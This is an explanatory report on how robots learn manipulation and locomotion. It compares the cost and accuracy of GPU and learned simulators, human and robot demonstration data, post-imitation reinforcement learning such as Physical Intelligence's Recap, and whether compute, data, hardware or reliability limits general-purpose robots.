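Zaremba said that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever data was plentiful, and that a lack of data had held robotics back. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning on data it generated itself. By 2021 he believed that pretraining, such as teaching a network to predict the next word, improved models about 100 times more cheaply, but robotics had no comparable body of data to pretrain on.

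Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued. The closure therefore reflects OpenAI's priorities as well as the difficulty of the problem. The team had already generated 13,000 years of simulated experience, so the data it lacked was broad recordings of the physical world. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) reported that researchers were divided over whether simulation alone would be enough for complex tasks such as assembling electronics.

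OpenAI started a new robotics team in 2024 and dissolved it in November 2026. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company moved the researchers to other groups because its general-purpose models had proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs.

### Simulators on graphics chips

OpenAI ran its simulations on ordinary processors. Nvidia's Isaac Gym runs thousands of simulated robots on the same GPU that trains the network, which avoids moving data between machines. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes Isaac Gym's successor, says that this approach cut training times from days to hours.

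Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 methods for robot hands, reports that one Nvidia A100 chip can simulate the type of hand OpenAI used at 150,000 steps a second. How much practice that provides depends on the length of a step. If each step covers a sixtieth of a second, the chip simulates 2,500 hours of practice an hour. If each covers a twelfth of a second, as OpenAI's decisions did, it simulates 12,500 hours, not far below the 17,500 that OpenAI got from 6,144 cores.

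The cost of practice hardly matters now for tasks that a GPU can simulate well. Even at the lower speed, a chip that rents for $2 an hour provides practice at 0.08 cents an hour. At that rate, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice would cost about $315,000, and 1,000 chips would finish it in a week. The same amount of practice on real robots would cost at least $3.9 billion, and 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would need 54 years.

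Much of this advantage disappears when a scene has many contacts. *GS-Playground* (2026) tested a GPU version of MuJoCo on increasingly crowded scenes. At a complexity of 50 on the researchers' scale, it ran at 1.71 frames a second, while their own simulator ran at 1,015 on an ordinary processor. The researchers had an interest in their simulator doing well, but GPUs do have difficulty with contact. They are fast when every copy of a simulation does the same work at the same time. According to *Sharing Structure, Not Decisions* (2026), a few copies in a batch of cloth simulations need far more calculation per step than the rest, and the others may have to wait for them.

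Cloth simulators also trade accuracy for speed. *Right-Side-Out* (2025) trained a robot in simulation to turn garments the right way out. During the hardest part of the task, a common fast simulator let the cloth pass through itself in more than 1,000 places. A more careful method ran slower than real time, even with many copies running at once. The simulator built for the paper had fewer than 20 of these errors and ran at about ten times real time with 64 copies. At $2 an hour for the chip, an hour of this practice costs 20 cents, which is about 250 times as much as an hour with the simulated hand but a fiftieth of the price of a robot-hour. For household tasks, then, the simulation's accuracy is a bigger concern than its cost.

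Simulating what a camera sees takes even more computing, so many projects first train a "teacher" policy that receives exact positions, speeds and friction from the simulator. They then train a "student" policy to choose the same actions using only camera images and joint readings, and put the student on the robot. Abuelsamen found that 54 of the 113 methods used such exact information when training in simulation, and about half of those added a student.

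### Walking, racing and dancing

Simulation has worked best for tasks in which a robot mainly has to control its own body. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot called ANYmal, using thousands of simulated copies of the robot on one GPU. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for uneven ground, and the policy then worked on the real robot. By comparison, a real four-legged robot trained with Dreamer took an hour to learn to walk on a flat floor.

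In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich raced a drone called Swift against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Swift trained in simulation for less than an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers used about a minute of real flight to measure how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator, and then trained Swift further.

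Humanoid robots have learned jumps, dances and athletes' celebrations in a similar way. ASAP, a system published in 2025 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, first trains a policy in simulation to copy recordings of people. The real robot then attempts the movements, and a second network learns to correct the simulator so that it reproduces the robot's actual movements.

These tasks avoid most of the physics that simulators get wrong. A drone in flight touches nothing, and a walking robot touches the ground at only a few points. Engineers can also measure the robot's own weight, motors and joints once and use the results wherever it goes, whereas a household robot also has to handle objects that nobody has measured.

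Mistakes are also easier to correct in walking than in handling objects. A robot whose foot slips by two centimetres can adjust on its next step, a fraction of a second later, but a glass that slips that far in a robot's hand may already be falling. A robot hand can move an object only through its contacts, and Abuelsamen points out that the fingers cannot control all the contact forces separately. An error in simulated friction therefore directly affects what the policy is meant to control.

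Simulation has worked for some manipulation tasks. *Right-Side-Out* transferred its policy to a real robot without real training data. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), another survey, describes reinforcement learning in simulation as the main method for turning objects in the hand, because people find it difficult to demonstrate such movements by remote control. Later systems have turned unfamiliar shapes with the palm facing down, where the hand also has to hold the object up. One project simulated touch sensors well enough for a real hand to control the strength of its grip without real training data, which OpenAI had not attempted in 2018. However, most of these results involve single skills with rigid objects, while housework requires many skills with soft ones.

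### Learned simulators

Dreamer's learned model is also a kind of simulator, and larger models trained on recordings can predict full video of what a robot will see after each action. With enough recordings of towels, such a model can learn how they move without anyone writing the equations. In 2021 Zaremba named powerful video models as one way to make robotics work, but warned that they would need far more computing than text models and would be hard to run in real time.

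Two models that Meta compared in June 2025 took very different amounts of computation to train. Nvidia's Cosmos generates video, while Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC predicts a compressed description of the next image, much as Dreamer does. Meta trained V-JEPA 2-AC to predict the effects of actions using 62 hours of robot recordings, and adapted Cosmos to the same collection. According to Epoch AI, the total training compute was 2.3 × 10²² FLOP for V-JEPA 2-AC and 1.4 × 10²⁴ for Cosmos, about 60 times as much.

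Meta used both V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos to control a robot arm by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the best. V-JEPA 2-AC tried 8,000 actions in 16 seconds, and Cosmos tried 800 in four minutes. Each action covered about a quarter of a second, so V-JEPA 2-AC simulated 125 times faster than real time and Cosmos slightly slower than real time. At $2 an hour for the chip, a simulated hour costs about 1.6 cents with V-JEPA 2-AC and $2.40 with Cosmos. Generating detailed video therefore costs thousands of times as much as the GPU simulation of a hand, and much closer to the price of a robot-hour.

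Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates video of an environment in real time at 24 frames a second, but keeps the environment consistent for only a few minutes. According to Shao, OpenAI planned at the start of 2026 to base its robotics work on its video model Sora, but then turned to its general-purpose models.

Errors limit how long such a simulation remains useful, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose every step adds an error e and also enlarges the existing error by a fraction a. After n steps the total is

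e × ((1 + a)ⁿ − 1) / a

If a video model misplaces a cup by 0.1 millimetres at each step and existing errors do not grow, the cup is off by at most 1 centimetre after 100 steps. If existing errors grow by 5% a step, it is off by up to 26 centimetres. Errors grow like this when a small difference changes what happens next, such as whether a finger catches the handle or misses it. Errors also build up in a physics simulator, but the simulator follows fixed rules, while in a video model's output the cup may disappear when it passes behind the hand.

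The recordings also bias the model because most robot demonstrations show successful attempts. A model trained on few examples of dropped cups may predict that a bad grasp will work, and a policy trained inside that model can then learn to use the bad grasp.

### Checking a claim about simulation

Four checks help to judge how much real experience a simulation has replaced.

1. **Look for a test on a real robot, and count the attempts.** Only 70 of Abuelsamen's 113 papers say how many attempts their success rates are based on. The definition of success matters as well: one paper required a hand to hold an object for 20 seconds, and another for half a second in simulation.
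2. **Find out which objects the robot handled.** OpenAI's cube had sensors inside, and performance fell sharply without them. Success with one rigid object says little about a different one, still less about clothes.
3. **Add up the real data.** OpenAI trained its cube policy entirely in simulation, but used measurements of the real hand to set up the simulator. Swift needed about a minute of flight. Some learned simulators need thousands of hours of recordings, which someone had to collect.
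4. **Include the computing that ran the simulation.** The published compute for the cube run leaves out nearly 30,000 processor cores. A quoted speed also needs the length of each step, the number of contacts and whether the simulator produced camera images.

### Evaluation, and the case for real contact

In 2021 Eric Jang, then a robotics researcher at Google, explained why he used to oppose simulation. Real rooms are messy without any effort, but someone has to program the mess into a simulated one. A researcher who wanted a robot to practise with a new toy could buy the toy and put it in front of the robot, while simulating a Rubik's cube properly could take weeks.

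Jang changed his mind after three years on a project that relied mainly on real robots. The main reason was the cost of testing. The uncertainty in a measured success rate p after N attempts is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

At a success rate of 50%, 5,000 attempts give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, or a 95% range of about 1.4 points either way. If each attempt takes three minutes including the reset, testing each version of the policy takes 250 robot-hours, or $9,500 at $38 an hour. A general-purpose robot needs tests in many rooms and on many tasks, so small improvements are almost impossible to detect. Jang concluded that researchers would have to do much of their testing in software, including learned simulators.

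There is a strong argument for using simulation to compare policies, because a simulator can rank them correctly without being perfect. If it underestimates every policy by 20 points, the order is still right. In December 2025 Google DeepMind used its video model Veo to rank eight versions of a robot policy and checked the results against more than 1,600 real attempts. The predicted success rates were inaccurate, but the ranking was largely right. A simulator can also get the ranking wrong, as it did with OpenAI's robot hand, where manually chosen randomisation scored higher in simulation but far lower on the robot.

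Training is more demanding, because a policy will learn to exploit any error that raises its reward. Jang accepted that simulators still had the faults that had made him sceptical, and favoured building them from real data. Swift and ASAP both did this, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a simulator that learned how each joint of a robotic hand behaves from movements the real hand had recorded by itself. For housework, such corrections would have to cover thousands of objects as well as the robot, and would require real contact with those objects. Sergey Levine, who led Google's 2016 grasping project, is sceptical of substitutes for real robot data in general.

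Research on robot hands has been moving towards real data. Of the papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 13 from 2023 trained in simulation and four learned from human demonstrations. In 2024, 18 used demonstrations and 15 used simulation, and in 2025 demonstrations accounted for 22 of the 34 papers. Fashion and cheaper equipment for recording demonstrations may explain part of the change. But simulated practice was also getting cheaper over this period, which suggests that price was no longer the main obstacle.

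## Replacing trial and error with demonstrations, video and pretrained models

Most developers of general-purpose robots now train a network to copy recorded movements, then use trial and error to make it more reliable. This takes far less experience than OpenAI Five needed. One of the largest collections of recordings holds over 500,000 hours, about 1/800 of OpenAI Five's practice. A network trained on it completed three simple tasks 99% of the time. Success rates are still lower when the task, the robot or the room is new.

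### Why developers turned to demonstrations

A robot moving at random will almost never fold a shirt. Google's QT-Opt arms needed a scripted routine even to start learning to grasp, and folding a shirt takes many grasps in the right order. If a person steers the robot through the task, the recording contains a sensible action for every moment of it.

Developers have also started from networks already trained on images and text from the web, which gets round part of the shortage of pretraining data that Zaremba described. In the May 2026 talk *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, jimchris says that Google's RT-1 showed how much real robot recordings mattered, and that later systems such as Physical Intelligence's π0 took a pretrained vision-language network and added a part that produces movements. The result is a robot foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data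 and then adapted to control robots.

The pretrained part already connects the word "mug" with pictures of mugs, so the robot recordings don't have to teach that. But jimchris warns against concluding that pretraining has solved the hard part, because these systems still need a lot of robot data and further training for each use.

### From camera image to motor

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it works. Suppose someone tells the robot to peel vegetables.

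1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images of the scene. The network also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A separate network breaks the command into steps and supplies the next one, such as "pick up the peeler". An image generator can add pictures of what the cameras should see once the step is complete.
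3. A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters, adapted from Google's Gemma 3, processes the images and text together. The text also includes a requested speed and quality.
4. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the result to produce the next 50 target positions for the joints. Most of the robots take 50 targets a second, so this is one second of movement.
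5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 targets while the networks prepare the next set from newer images.
6. At each joint, a simple controller compares the target with the actual position and sets the motor's force.

The last step, converting target joint angles into torques, needs no learning. If an elbow should be at 30.5 degrees and is at 30, a controller set to 4 newton-metres per degree applies 2 newton-metres, less a little damping to stop the arm from overshooting. Producing movements in sets also helps with the slowness of large networks, because the robot gets 50 targets a second even though the action expert runs only two or three times a second.

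During training, the network learns to reproduce recorded movements, but it can't just average them. If half the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would hit the cup. π0.7 therefore uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in small steps.

Suppose a recorded movement is 10 millimetres to the right, and the random starting number is −2. The training program mixes the two in varying proportions and trains the network to predict their difference, 12. When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement, so the network predicts the difference from the images and the current number. π0.7 takes five steps, each adding a fifth of the predicted difference. If every prediction is 12, each step adds 2.4, and the number goes from −2 to 10. With other starting numbers, the same network can produce a movement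 to the left around the cup, but it should rarely produce one in the middle.

### How much recorded data there is

The totals below mix different kinds of experience. Robot data consists of recordings from a robot's own cameras and joints. Human data comes from people doing tasks themselves, recorded either on ordinary video or with devices that also capture their hand movements.

| Date | Model or dataset | Kind of data | Amount |
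|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | RT-1 (Google) | Robot | about 130,000 episodes |
| October 2023 | Open X-Embodiment (many laboratories) | Robot | over 1 million episodes |
| October 2024 | π0 (Physical Intelligence) | Robot | about 10,000 hours |
| March 2025 | GR00T N1 (Nvidia) | Simulated, alongside robot and human data | 780,000 simulated episodes, or 6,500 hours |
| April 2025 | π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | Robot, from mobile robots in homes, alongside other robot and web data | about 400 hours from the homes |
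| November 2025 | GEN-0 (Generalist) | Human, from wearable devices | 270,000 hours |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 (Generalist) | Human, from wearable devices | over 500,000 hours |
| April 2026 | π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | Robot, human video and web data | no total given |
| August 2026 | GEN-1.5 (Generalist) | Recorded physical activity, no simulation | no total given |

The first five rows show the amounts usually quoted for these projects, and the other amounts come from the developers' own publications. Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers on 13 October 2026, but its announcement doesn't include the amount of training data.

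Generalist's figures are easy to misread as hours of robot data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* compares its 270,000 hours with other companies' robot datasets and credits them to "robot data operations". Five months later, Generalist explained that it had pretrained both GEN-0 and GEN-1 on recordings from cheap devices worn by people, without any robot data. The growth is plausible, since Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and 22 weeks at that rate would bring the total to 490,000.

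Human recordings are growing faster partly because making them doesn't require buying or steering a robot. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes data from real humanoid robots as costly and slow to collect. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, points out that operators also work slowly by remote control, often without feeling what the robot touches. It has experimented with handheld copies of a robot's gripper, which let people work directly on the objects.

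### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares robot data with the text and images used to train language models. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots. The 100,000-year estimate comes from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and is based on how long a person would need to read or view the language models' training data.

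Text alone gives a number of about the right size. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each worth three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 86,000 years to read the same text.

15 trillion × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words

250 words × 525,600 minutes ≈ 131 million words a year

11 trillion ÷ 131 million ≈ 86,000 years

When Goldberg wrote, the largest reported teleoperated dataset held about one year of recordings, which teams had collected in less than a year. Goldberg concludes that, at current rates, it would take 100,000 years to produce a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

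That date holds only if collection never speeds up. Generalist's 10,000 hours a week add up to 59 years of recordings a year, which would shorten the wait to 1,700 years. If the rate also doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the eleventh year. Goldberg would not count all of these hours, since people, not robots, made the recordings, but real robot data is growing too. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of it in four years. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data, or 11 years, in one year.

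The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot movement, which is harder to defend. An hour of reading covers 15,000 words. An hour of robot data at 50 target positions a second contains 180,000 positions for each joint, plus video from several cameras. But most positions are nearly the same as the one before, so neither hours nor tokens measure how much there is to learn.

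A robot probably doesn't need as many hours of data as language models get from text. Its network has already learned from the web what a fridge is and that milk belongs in it, so robot data mainly has to cover movement and contact. For comparison, a five-year-old has been awake for a total of only two and a half years.

But some hours of robot data are much less useful than an hour of varied text. Ambi's 22 years of data come from sorting over 100 million parcels, at about seven seconds each, and include no dishes or laundry. Robot data also has a problem that text does not. jimchris points out that each recording comes from one robot body with its own controller and surroundings, so it isn't guaranteed to help a different robot.

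Experiments support the emphasis on variety. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, although both had the same amount of data. Generalist likewise found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. The 100,000-year figure gives a fair idea of how little robot data exists, but it is not an estimate of how much a robot needs.

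Goldberg proposes putting robots to work early on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering wherever learning is unreliable, and letting them collect data while they bring in revenue. Ambi does this, so Goldberg has an interest in the idea. Its sorting machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens.

### Whether human recordings can replace robot data

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, according to Goldberg, and much of it shows people handling objects. Goldberg considers it unreliable for training robots because software can't recover precise finger movements from a flat image. In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes a broader argument about every substitute for robot data, including simulation, human video and handheld grippers.

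A substitute for real robot data is useful only if the robot can physically do what the recording shows, people can record the behaviour with the substitute, and the network treats the substitute and the robot as the same kind of situation. According to Levine, the last condition gets harder to meet as networks improve, because a more capable network is better at distinguishing a human hand from a gripper and can learn a separate behaviour for each. Researchers can hide the difference, for example by blanking out the hands, but that also removes information the network could have used. Levine therefore accepts substitutes as a supplement to real data, but not as a replacement.

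One reader commented on the essay that the useful question is how much experience of the real task a learner needs. A tennis player, for example, can develop most of their skill in drills before playing real opponents.

Generalist's results are the strongest evidence for that reply. Generalist gave GEN-1 only about an hour of robot data for each task, and the network had to adapt to both the robot and the task using that data.

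| Success rate | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is clearer evidence for the value of human recordings than the later rise to 99%, because the first two columns compare the same type of network with and without pretraining. GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and other improvements, so more data alone does not explain the rise to 99%. The company ran the tests itself, on simple tasks, and says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

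In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that the company's next model could attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Its success rate averaged 59% over ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or a jar. Ten small adjustments to the network, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised the average to 83%. These adjustments changed the network's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what the tasks required.

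*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, reports that adding human video to a robot model's training nearly doubled its performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. This happened only if the model had already trained on a sufficiently wide variety of robot data, and the benefit was largest with the most varied data. Levine's argument implies that stronger networks will treat people and robots as separate. The finding that broader training made human video more useful is evidence against that, though the need for robot data first supports his side.

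Human recordings are also more useful when the hand or tool in them resembles the robot's. *Imitating What Works* (2026) notes that copying the pose of a human hand works much less well for a two-fingered gripper than for a robot hand shaped like ours. Its method teaches the robot the grasp separately from the movement that follows, and uses simulation to filter out unsuitable grasps. Recording people as they use handheld grippers avoids much of this problem. In a simulated comparison, *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) found that policies trained on such recordings reached 88.1% of the performance of policies trained on robot demonstrations.

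Human recordings can therefore supply nearly all the training hours, at least for simple tasks, and the amount of robot data needed for a new task has fallen quickly. GEN-0 got its best results with over 550 hours of task-specific data, while GEN-1 needed about one hour. But Generalist's recordings come from devices built for the purpose, so its results are little evidence of how useful the 35,000 years of video on YouTube would be.

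### How imitation fails

A robot that copies people will sometimes put its gripper in slightly the wrong place. It is then in a situation a little different from any in the recordings, which makes a bigger mistake more likely. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives these compounding errors as the reason it is easy to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

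The length of the task makes this worse. Suppose that at each of T timesteps there is a small probability ε that the robot leaves familiar situations, and that it never finds its way back. If it gets lost at timestep t, it wastes the remaining T − t. Adding these up gives, as long as getting lost is rare,

expected timesteps lost ≈ ε × T² / 2

With ε at one in 10,000, a robot loses half a timestep on average in a task of 100 timesteps and about 50 in a task of 1,000, a hundred times the loss for a task ten times as long. A high success rate on single grasps is therefore weak evidence that a robot can tidy a kitchen.

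Copying also limits a robot to the skill of the people it copies. GEN-0 and π0 both took about 34 seconds to fold the same type of box. GEN-1 takes about 12 seconds. Generalist attributes the improvement partly to learning from experience and partly to its recordings, since people wearing the recording devices move faster than people steering robots.

Poor demonstrations can even do harm. Ai and colleagues trained models to fold laundry on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings, and on all of them. Models trained by ordinary imitation could get worse as weaker recordings were added. When every recording was labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, the models kept improving, because they could then be prompted for fast, high-quality folding. π0.7 receives the same labels along with its commands.

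Unfamiliar conditions also lower success rates. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, but between 60% and 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. It can't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer if simply asked to, but it can do much of the job if a person talks it through each step. Ai and colleagues then used those spoken instructions to train a network that guides the robot without human help. They can't be sure which tasks are truly new, because their dataset is too large to rule out similar examples.

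Some of the drop in performance on a new robot comes from the robot itself. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although its training data showed laundry folded only by other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who knew the other robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms.

Earlier models also tended to repeat whatever the recordings usually showed. If a robot had only put rubbish in the bin and dishes in the tub, telling it to do the reverse often had little effect. π0.7 was much better at following such instructions. To move food from the microwave back to the fridge, it needed generated pictures of the intended result as well as the verbal instruction.

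### Practice after imitation

Reinforcement learning can correct the mistakes a robot actually makes, and a robot that has already learned by imitation succeeds often enough to learn from its rewards. Physical Intelligence added such practice to its π0.6 model with a method named Recap. The accompanying paper, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the procedure:

1. Train the policy on demonstrations. Train a second network to estimate how many timesteps remain until the task is complete.
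2. Let the robot attempt the task. An expert may take over to correct a serious mistake, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Retrain the second network on all the attempts, and use it to judge each action by how much progress followed.
4. Label the better actions "positive" and the others "negative". All human corrections count as positive.
5. Retrain the policy on everything, including the failures, with these labels attached. When the robot works, always ask it for positive actions.

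The judgement in step 3 covers the next 50 timesteps. Suppose the network estimates that 500 timesteps remain before the robot picks up the part of an espresso machine that holds the coffee. If the estimate is 430 after 50 timesteps, it has fallen by 20 more than the time elapsed, and the action scores +20. If the robot has gripped the part at a bad angle, the estimate may rise to 600, and the action scores −150. The robot can therefore learn that the grip was the mistake, even though the failure comes later, when the part won't fit into the machine.

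The paper reports the amount of practice as a number of attempts, so the hours below are estimates. They assume that every attempt lasted as long as the time limit in the tests, and they leave out the time spent on resets.

| Task | Attempts | Practice | Cost at $38 an hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 33 hours | $1,300 | 50% more successes an hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 737 | 102 hours | $3,900 | over twice as many successes an hour, about half the failures |
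| Making espresso | 843 | 47 hours | $1,800 | over twice as many successes an hour, about half the failures |
| Assembling boxes | 1,920 | 320 hours | $12,000 | twice as many successes an hour |

After this practice, the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the tasks. The main exception was varied laundry. It also made coffee from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night. In a separate test, practice taught it to stop folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and its success rate reached 97%. The paper's main text says this took no human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 attempts that included corrections.

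These amounts are tiny beside OpenAI Five's 394 million hours, mainly because the robots had already learned most of what they needed by imitation. The learning method also mattered. When Physical Intelligence trained on the same recorded attempts with a version of PPO, the on-policy method OpenAI Five used, the results were far worse than with Recap.

Later work has reduced the practice robots need and made that practice more widely useful. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots worked faster on precise tasks after only a few hours of data. A month later it trained π0.7 on recordings that included its specialist robots' practice. Without further training for each task, the model matched the specialists at making espresso, doing laundry and building boxes, and it was faster at varied laundry and box building. A general model can therefore learn by imitation what one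 robot learned by trial and error.

Recap still relies on people to judge the robot's attempts, step in when something goes wrong and reset the scene. A home robot would need a cheaper source of this labour for every new chore it practises.

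## Testing whether compute, data, hardware or reliability holds robots back

The cost of experience is only one possible explanation for why robots lag. Developers may have trained robot models with too little compute, or relied on simulators that are too inaccurate or too expensive. Robot bodies may be too clumsy. Or robots may have most of the skills already, while a home demands a lower failure rate than AI can reach without supervision. Several of these could be true at once, but they predict different things:

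- If compute is the limit, robot models trained with more of it should be more capable, and good robots should appear only after much larger training runs.
- If experience is the limit, adding varied recordings should improve a robot whose body and design stay the same.
- If simulators are too inaccurate, the best robots should be the ones that learned most from the real world. If simulators are too expensive, they should take up most of the computing.
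- If hardware is the limit, a robot should fail even when a skilled person steers it.
- If reliability is the limit, robots should find work first where mistakes are cheap or someone is nearby to help.

### Compute

Recent robot models have used about as much training compute as the game agents. Epoch AI estimates 6.1 × 10²² FLOP for π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, while OpenAI Five used 6.7 × 10²². Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 used 5.8 × 10²³, about five times AlphaStar's total. Neither robot model can do general housework, so the compute that produced a champion at one game was not enough for a general-purpose robot. This is a weak test, though, because the game agents were not general either, and a wider range of skills may need more compute.

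Comparing robot models with each other is more informative. PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from 2022, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 41 times as much as π0.5, yet π0.5 could tidy bedrooms that were not in its training data. Almost all of PaLM-SayCan's compute went into a language model that chose the robot's next step. This did little to improve the arm's movements, which were controlled by much smaller networks.

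In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that robot models also use about a hundredth of the compute of the largest AI models in other fields. Its researchers collected models tested on a real manipulation task and could estimate the compute of 26. They fitted a trend line to the 14 that ranked among the five largest at release, and compared it with a similar line for AI in general. The robot line reaches 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is higher than any robot model from 2025 in the dataset. The gap between individual models can be larger than the gap between the trend lines. Grok 4, the largest language model in the series, used about 860 times as much compute as GR00T-N1.5.

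These totals include all the training behind any network that affects the robot's movements. If a developer starts from a network already trained on images and text, Epoch AI counts that earlier training too. The robot-specific part is much smaller. Among ten models for which the researchers could separate it, the largest was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5, or roughly a sixth of that model's total.

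The totals exclude the compute used to run simulations or generate training data, which can exceed the compute they include. Nvidia's Cosmos video models produced some of the data for GR00T-N1, an earlier version of GR00T-N1.5. The largest Cosmos model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times GR00T-N1's total. Epoch AI also left out models whose compute it could not estimate to within a factor of about 30, including Google's Gemini Robotics. It searched for larger robot training runs up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of any.

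Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of data is a key constraint. Many of the best robot models come from companies that also build much larger language models, so these companies have the chips but presumably see little benefit in using more of them on robots. The researchers also relied on robotics experts' views and on a conference talk that compared the largest public robot datasets with the text used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on expert opinion and on ruling out a shortage of chips, and a company might keep its robot models small for other reasons.

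Later disclosures make the size of the gap less certain. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this total includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining. A reply to the post notes that the strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

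The correction hardly affects Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, because its series contains only three Claude models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the largest runs in 2025 belonged to other companies. But it does affect what the estimate means, because some of the best models of 2026 used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which makes FLOP an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do. If a robot model used 1% of the usual compute, that doesn't necessarily mean it is only 1% as capable.

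Robot companies are also preparing to use much more compute. 腾讯科技 reported in September 2026 that Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training its Helix models. At the earlier assumption of 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would buy 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times what Grok 4 used. Figure will presumably spread the money over years and many experiments, but the commitment is strong evidence that robot developers already know larger training runs help.

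Putting a much larger model in charge of a robot also tests the compute explanation. Anthropic found that leading language models handled objects far better when they supervised a pretrained robot policy than when they controlled the arm directly. But the policy generally did better alone than with a supervisor. The best language models have closed most of that gap, and they help with tasks that the policy can't do by itself. OpenAI's general-purpose models can also control robots directly, but they aren't necessarily better at it than a small specialised network. For now, larger models seem to help robots more with deciding what to do than with carrying it out.

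### Models small enough for a robot

Large models are difficult to run on a robot. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) puts most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. For a given amount of data, training compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 5-billion-parameter model needs 1/200 as much as a trillion-parameter model. The small size of robot models could therefore account for a gap in training compute as large as the one Epoch AI reports, even if data were plentiful.

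Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which Chiam and colleagues consider the best computer made for robots, has about a tenth of the computing power of a B200, one of Nvidia's datacentre chips. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video of what will happen next, needs two datacentre chips to update its plan seven times a second. That is about 20 times the computing power of a Thor, so a robot with a Thor would get a new plan roughly once every three seconds, which is too slow to catch a falling cup.

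Putting a datacentre chip on the robot would use too much power. The chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a humanoid usually draws a few hundred watts in total and carries a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours. Even if the robot stood still, the chip would drain the battery in about an hour and a half, too short for a day's housework. This estimate uses figures from Chiam and colleagues, although they write that the battery would last only minutes.

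Developers can get around this by keeping the chip in a building and connecting the robot to it by radio. In a test by Chiam and colleagues, one B300 chip ran DreamZero for seven robots in turn. Each calculation supplied 1.6 seconds of movement, and 99% of the results arrived within 1.16 seconds, so no robot ran out of instructions. The test assumed a nearby chip and a fast connection, and used a shortened calculation whose quality the researchers had not checked. A robot would still need its own computer for balance and emergency stops in case the connection failed.

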